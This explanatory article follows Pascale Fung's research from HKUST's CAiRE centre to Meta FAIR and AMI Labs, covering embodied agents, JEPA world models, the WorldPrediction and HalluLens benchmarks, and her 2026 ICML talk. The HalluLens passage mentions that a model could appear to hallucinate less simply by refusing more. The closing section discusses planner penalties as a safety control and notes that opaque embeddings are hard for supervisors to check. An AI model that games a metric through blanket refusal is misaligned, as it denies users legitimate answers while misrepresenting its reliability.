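The scoring has a problem, though. In formal logic, the first two premises still imply that she will study late, whatever anyone adds about opening hours, and the question is what "necessarily" follows. Wilie and colleagues used the majority vote of human annotators as the correct answer. A model that keeps its first answer may therefore be answering the question literally, and the test partly measures whether models interpret a conversation as people do.

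The group also worked on images. Vision models usually divide a picture into equal squares, which can split an object between squares. In the February paper, Chen and colleagues instead divided pictures along the edges of objects and their parts. On simple computer-generated scenes, a model trained this way learned faster and was better at counting objects and naming their shapes and materials. They had not yet shown the same gain on photographs.

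### Students and colleagues at Meta

Ziwei Ji and Yejin Bang, two members of the group, also led the 2025 hallucination papers while interning at Meta's FAIR lab, and both kept their HKUST email addresses. Such internships are common for doctoral students and don't mean that either had left the university.

It is less certain whether Delong Chen, the first author of the two image papers, had left HKUST. *Embodied AI Agents* lists all 21 authors, including Chen, only under Meta AI Research. But it lists Fung that way too, and she still held her chair in Hong Kong.

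Samuel Cahyawijaya, Bryan Wilie and Etsuko Ishii, who wrote several of the 2024 papers with Fung, are not credited on any of these three Meta papers. They may have worked with her on other things, but there is no sign that the group moved to Paris as a whole.

### CAiRE after Fung

In June 2025, CAiRE's *Leadership* page still named Fung as director, but this is poor evidence that she still held the post. Her biography there includes her two fellowships from 2015 but not those from 2020 and 2022, so nobody seems to have revised it for about five years. The page would probably still have named her if someone else had become director.

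The home page was also out of date in August 2026. Its latest news was the November 2023 symposium, and its highlights included the announcement of the centre's opening in 2018.

HKUST's lists of appointments don't name a successor either. The School of Engineering's *New Faculty and Administrative Appointments* (2024) announced a new director for the Big Data Institute from May 2024 but none for CAiRE. HKUST's *Annual Report 2024-2025* includes an interim director for its institute for advanced study among the year's senior appointments, but nobody for CAiRE. The engineering newsletter might have left CAiRE out because the centre belonged to all four schools, and the annual report may not cover every research centre. These omissions make a publicly announced successor less likely, but HKUST could have appointed someone quietly.

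None of this proves that CAiRE closed. University centres often neglect their websites, and CAiRE's was still online at HKUST's address nearly two years after Fung was first listed as being at Meta. The publication list of Tsai's AI Ethics and Governance Lab runs to 2026, so at least some of the centre's members kept working on its subjects. The centre's technical work, which had relied heavily on Fung's students, is harder to trace. The two hallucination papers from 2025 list HKUST but not CAiRE, whereas the July 2024 paper gave the centre's name first.

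### HKUST's newer AI bodies

HKUST had meanwhile become involved in other, larger AI projects. Its provost, Yike Guo, also directs the Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Centre (HKGAI), which HKUST credits with Hong Kong's first large language model. HKGAI built it by taking a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and adjusting all of its parameters through further training, which costs far less than training a new model of that size.

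In May 2025 the university opened the Von Neumann Institute under Jiaya Jia, a computer vision specialist. According to Asia Education Review's *Hong Kong introduced bay area's first industry-focused AI research institute* (2025), Jia planned to hire more than 30 researchers and professors and take on more than 150 doctoral students within five years. The institute works with companies to turn research into products, and its examples included robots that imitate human movement and the use of large datasets in public health. The Hong Kong AI Research and Development Institute is a separate government project with a budget of HK$1 billion for its first five years.

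The Von Neumann Institute opened seven months after Fung's first dated appearance as a Meta director, but these bodies may not have been meant to replace CAiRE. Neither HKUST's article on Guo nor Asia Education Review's report of the launch mentions Fung or CAiRE. Guo had been provost since December 2022, when Fung still ran the centre, and he spoke at her symposium in 2023. The purposes also differ. CAiRE set out to bring social scientists and philosophers into AI research, while the Von Neumann Institute is for industrial applications and HKGAI's main achievement is a language model. HKUST could have wanted the institute and HKGAI even if Fung had stayed.

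## What did Fung work on at Meta FAIR, and where did it lead?

At Meta, Fung turned from language alone to AI that helps people act in physical surroundings. Fung and colleagues set out the plan in *Embodied AI Agents*, published in June 2025. The paper defines an agent as a program that works out the steps of a task on its own, and an embodied agent as one with a visible, virtual or physical form.

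Fung and her colleagues' examples are avatars that talk and gesture, assistants in wearable devices such as smart glasses, and robots. Glasses can't move anything, but the group counts them as embodied because they share the wearer's view and work through the wearer's actions.

### Modelling the world and the user

All of these agents need to predict what will happen next. A physical world model represents objects, their positions, how they move and what actions do to them, so an agent can compare possible actions before anyone acts. A mental world model represents what a person believes, wants, intends and feels. Suppose a man thinks his keys are in a drawer, but his wife has moved them. A physical model can track where the keys are, but the agent also needs a mental model of the man's mistaken belief to predict that he will look in the drawer.

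Fung and colleagues describe a mental state as a set of written descriptions of things such as attention, goals, beliefs about other people's beliefs, and feelings, the subject of Fung's earlier emotion research. They note that the list is incomplete. In *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) credit Fung's paper with formally defining the mental world model, which overstates how formal its definition is. Liu and colleagues add equations for how surroundings, memory, observations and actions determine what comes next.

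An agent that accompanies someone for months also needs memory, which current models handle badly. Changing a model's weights after training is slow and can erase old knowledge. The working memory of a conversation grows until it is too big to use. A separate database is more practical, but it stores everything uncompressed. Fung and colleagues want an "episodic memory" that compresses experience, so that its size grows more slowly than the time an agent spends with its user. This was still a research goal in 2025.

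### Buying a metro ticket

Fung gave an example of how these parts fit together in a July 2026 talk, which survives in edited translation in 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* (雷峰网, or Leiphone, is a Chinese technology news site). A traveller wearing smart glasses enters a Paris metro station for the first time and needs a ticket. Putting the talk and the paper together, the agent would have to:

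1. Recognise the ticket machine and check its memory. If the traveller has used the station before, it can stay quiet.
2. Infer the goal. Someone standing at a ticket machine probably wants a ticket, but might be waiting for a friend.
3. Plan the steps, such as choosing a language, selecting a ticket and paying.
4. Show or say each step when the traveller needs it, or buy the ticket on the traveller's phone instead.
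5. Watch what happens and change the plan if, say, the machine rejects the card.

The second step is already difficult. A Meta team collected 3,477 recordings from 348 people and tested whether vision-language models, which process both images and text, could infer what the wearer wanted to do. The best model chose the right goal from a list 84 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for people. When models had to state the goal themselves, they gave a relevant one only 55 percent of the time. Stating the goal without a list is closer to real use, because someone at a ticket machine doesn't give the model a set of goals to choose from.

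Glasses that can read a ticket machine can also read private information, such as the number on a bank card. Fung and colleagues suggest encrypting personal data on the device. With federated learning, each device could help improve a shared model by sending only the changes computed from its data, but an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the data from those changes. Differential privacy, which adds random noise, makes this harder but can reduce accuracy. Encryption protects the wearer's data from a thief, but it doesn't help passers-by who never agreed to be recorded.

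A human-like agent may also lead people to overestimate its abilities, believe its mistakes or act on advice they would otherwise have ignored. Fung and colleagues recommend telling users clearly what an agent can and cannot do. Yet they also list greater user trust among the benefits of embodiment, and they want avatars to show convincing emotion. Telling users about an agent's limits seems a weak remedy when the rest of the design encourages people to forget them.

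### How JEPA predicts and plans

JEPA, the design LeCun had promoted in Hong Kong in 2023, predicts an embedding of a future scene (a list of numbers that summarises it) rather than every pixel. Predicting every pixel takes a lot of computation, and most of the pixels don't matter. A robot reaching for a cup, for example, doesn't need to predict how the curtains will move.

1. **Encode.** A network E turns the present image x into an embedding, E(x).
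2. **Predict.** A second network, P, takes that embedding and a possible action a, and predicts the embedding of the next scene, P(E(x), a).
3. **Compare.** In training, the program also has the real next image, x′. It encodes x′ and measures the distance D between the prediction and the real result.
4. **Plan.** After training, the program encodes an image of the goal, predicts the results of many possible action sequences, and picks the sequence whose result is nearest the goal.

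The training objective is to make this error small:

L = D( P(E(x), a), E(x′) )

If E gives every image the same embedding, the prediction is always right but contains no information about the world. Researchers call this collapse. One way to prevent it is to add a term that pushes the embeddings of different examples apart.

In an example of the planning step with invented numbers, the goal's embedding is (4, 1). The model predicts that pushing a cup left will give (1, 1) and pushing it right will give (4, 2). The distances from the goal are |1 − 4| + |1 − 1| = 3 and |4 − 4| + |2 − 1| = 1, so the program pushes the cup right. It carries out only the first action of its plan, then takes a new image and plans again.

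*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports a test of this method on robot arms. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the model learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video. It could then control arms without training on the particular task. However, the researchers supplied the subgoals, so the model did not have to divide a long task into stages. 雷峰网 counts V-JEPA 2 among the achievements of Fung and LeCun's team, but Fung is not one of its authors.

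Fung and colleagues' results for the glasses came from a different kind of planner, which wrote its predictions in sentences. It raised the success rate on a planning test by 20 percent relative to prompting existing models. They said JEPA-based planners for glasses still needed to be explored.

### Choosing actions from video

Guiding someone through a recipe requires predictions about actions that take seconds or minutes. *WorldPrediction* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2025), with Fung as last author, introduced a benchmark for such predictions. In its 825 world-modelling items, the model sees pictures from before and after an action and must choose which of four video clips shows what caused the change. In another 570 items, it must choose the right order for three to ten steps, again from four options.

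A model could pick the correct clip just by matching its kitchen to the one in the pictures. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced that clip with one of the same action filmed elsewhere or from another angle, and took the wrong answers from that new setting too.

Guessing would score 25 percent. Qwen2.5-VL did best on single actions, with 57.0 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on ordering steps, with 38.1 percent. Programs that generated video of the result and compared it with the second picture barely beat chance.

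The benchmark's human score is perfect because two people tried every item and the team kept only those that both got right. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were also at a disadvantage because they were given captions written by Qwen2.5-VL instead of the pictures or clips, so their scores partly measure the quality of the captions.

Chen, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *VL-JEPA*, a paper whose last two authors are LeCun and Fung, applied the JEPA idea to answers in words. Their example is the question of what will happen if someone flips a light switch down. "The lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both correct, but a model that learns to predict exact words has to treat them as quite different answers. VL-JEPA predicts an embedding of the answer, in which the two sentences can be close together:

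L = D(Ŝ, S)

S is the embedding of the correct answer and Ŝ is the model's prediction. Training also pushes the embeddings of different answers apart to prevent collapse. A separate decoder turns the prediction into text when someone needs to read it.

To test whether this helps, Chen and colleagues trained VL-JEPA and a conventional model on the same data with the same vision encoder. These are the results after 15 million training samples.

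| Measure | Predicts words | Predicts embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the main trained network | 1 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters |
| Video caption score (CIDEr) | 7.1 | 14.8 |
| Correct video label among top five | 27.2% | 41.0% |

This is good evidence that predicting embeddings can be a more efficient way to learn. But both models were small and were tested on describing or labeling videos, which is easier than planning. For glasses, it may matter more that the decoder can run only when the scene changes, which cut the number of text outputs by a factor of about 2.85 at the same quality.

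The full VL-JEPA model scored 65.7 percent on single actions in WorldPrediction, beating the earlier 57.0. It embedded the before and after pictures together and picked the nearest clip, so it could match a change to an action without predicting an action's result. The model did worse at forecasting. When it predicted someone's next action in a kitchen, its score for including the right action among five guesses was 34.2 percent one second ahead and 11.7 percent ten seconds ahead, and an assistant would need to score much higher to warn the cook in time.

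### Hallucination, redefined

Fung also continued the hallucination research she had started in Hong Kong. Bang and colleagues built HalluLens partly because researchers had begun to use "hallucination" for factual errors of any kind. HalluLens keeps the two categories from the 2022 survey but redefines extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data.

If someone asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, a model trained on data up to September 2023 may answer Tokyo. The answer is wrong because Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but it isn't a hallucination because it agrees with the model's training data. A model that describes Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist, is hallucinating. Correcting the first answer requires newer information, whereas the second model should have responded that it had no information about the shop.

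HalluLens tests models on short answers, long answers and questions about invented things. A program writes new questions for each evaluation, so developers can't train a model on the answers. On short questions drawn from Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o made opposite trade-offs.

| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong when it answered | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% |
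| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% |

The benchmark also counts refusals because a developer could reduce hallucination simply by making a model refuse more often. Llama 3.1 405B treated about 7 percent of the invented things as real, and a small Mistral model about 86 percent.

The new definition is hard to apply because outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues therefore assumed that all 13 models had learned from Wikipedia. The definition also doesn't count a myth repeated from the training data as a hallucination, so anyone who needs true answers has to test for accuracy separately.

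### From Meta to AMI Labs

The VL-JEPA paper, from December 2025, still listed Fung and LeCun at Meta FAIR. In March 2026, their new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in a seed round. By July, Fung was speaking publicly as its chief research and innovation officer. She probably left Meta around the end of 2025 or in early 2026.

Fung does not appear to have explained publicly why she left. Her research changed little. In her July talk she described agents for wearable devices as work she had done at FAIR and was now doing at AMI. The embodied-agents paper also uses the name "AMI" for the design LeCun had proposed in 2022, in which a system predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the one that minimizes a cost function. The founders wanted to build this kind of system, but that doesn't explain why they preferred to do so outside Meta.

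### Fung's case against language models

On 7 July 2026 Fung gave the first invited talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. She argued that large language models are poorly suited to the physical world for two reasons.

Her first reason was that language models learn about the world second-hand, from what people have written about objects falling or colliding, and so cannot predict the forces involved. The second was that they are trained to produce fluent text, whereas an agent needs to reason about cause and effect. Fung added that hallucination is built into models that generate content. Such errors are more serious in a robot, which may hit something if it acts on a false prediction, than in text that a reader can ignore.

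Fung supported this with scores from five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | People | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPhy (physical reasoning) | 64.7% | 41.2% at best |
| IntPhys 2 (intuitive physics) | nearly perfect | 55.6% at best |
| PhysBench (objects and motion) | 95.9% | below 52% |
| PAI-Bench (physical common sense) | 93.2% | about 65% |
| WorldPrediction (actions and plans) | nearly perfect | 50% at best |

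The last figure is lower than the 57.0 percent in the WorldPrediction paper. The age of the models is a bigger problem. The DeepPhy comparison included GPT-4o, from 2024, and the WorldPrediction paper tested models from 2024 and early 2025. The scores show what those models couldn't do, but they are weak evidence about the language models of July 2026 and weaker still about what the whole approach can achieve.

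In 2025 there was already reason to doubt a strong version of Fung's argument, which holds that a system built on a language model can't control a body at all. Fung and colleagues themselves described robot controllers that start from vision-language models and then learn from recordings of people operating robots remotely. These robots can fold laundry or pick up objects to clean a room, though often only in settings like those in the recordings.

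Finding out whether JEPA would do better would require testing both kinds of model on the same tasks with similar computing power. The talk included one partial comparison, on IntPhys 2, in which JEPA models beat the general-purpose ones but did worse than people.

The "second-hand" argument also applies to JEPA more than the talk suggests. Vision-language models learn from images as well as text, and V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from recordings of other people's actions. Video shows a box moving but not how heavy it is. In the embodied-agents paper, Fung and her colleagues wrote that systems that learn only by observation struggle to tell correlation from causation, and they gave video-based JEPA as an example of observational learning. The robot recordings help because they link actions to results, but the laundry-folding robots also learned from such recordings.

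Fung's second argument is stronger, because comparing VL-JEPA with a conventional model tested the training objective directly. But developers don't just train language models to predict text. They also train them on human preferences and on whether they complete a task, and a model may have to learn something about physics to do well at either of these.

### Are world models safer?

AMI also claims that systems built on world models are safer and more controllable. The argument rests on the planning step. A program that predicts the result of an action before taking it can also check that result for danger:

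cost = distance from the goal + penalties

Suppose a robot is carrying hot coffee. Its designers could add a large penalty for any predicted future in which the cup comes near a child, and the planner would then choose another route. They could change the penalty without retraining the model, which is an advantage if the predictions are good.

But the penalty works only if the model predicts the danger. JEPA reduces computation by leaving out detail, and it might leave out a child's hand at the edge of the image. Fung and colleagues acknowledged that the usefulness of these models depends on how well their summaries capture cause and effect. Someone also has to think of each penalty in advance, because a planner will ignore any harm that has no penalty.

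A supervisor would also have trouble checking the predictions. Each VL-JEPA embedding is a list of 1,536 numbers, which a person can't read the way they could read "carry the cup past the child". Fung and colleagues conceded that JEPA-based planners are less transparent than their planner that writes sentences.

Fung and colleagues wrote that world models can improve safety, but they reported no safety test, and there is little direct evidence either way. The closest thing to a safety test is a pair of tests in the VL-JEPA paper that measure whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture. VL-JEPA scored 85.7 and 86.3 percent, while SmolVLM-2B, a conventional model of similar size that generates words, scored 87.5 and 88.8 percent.
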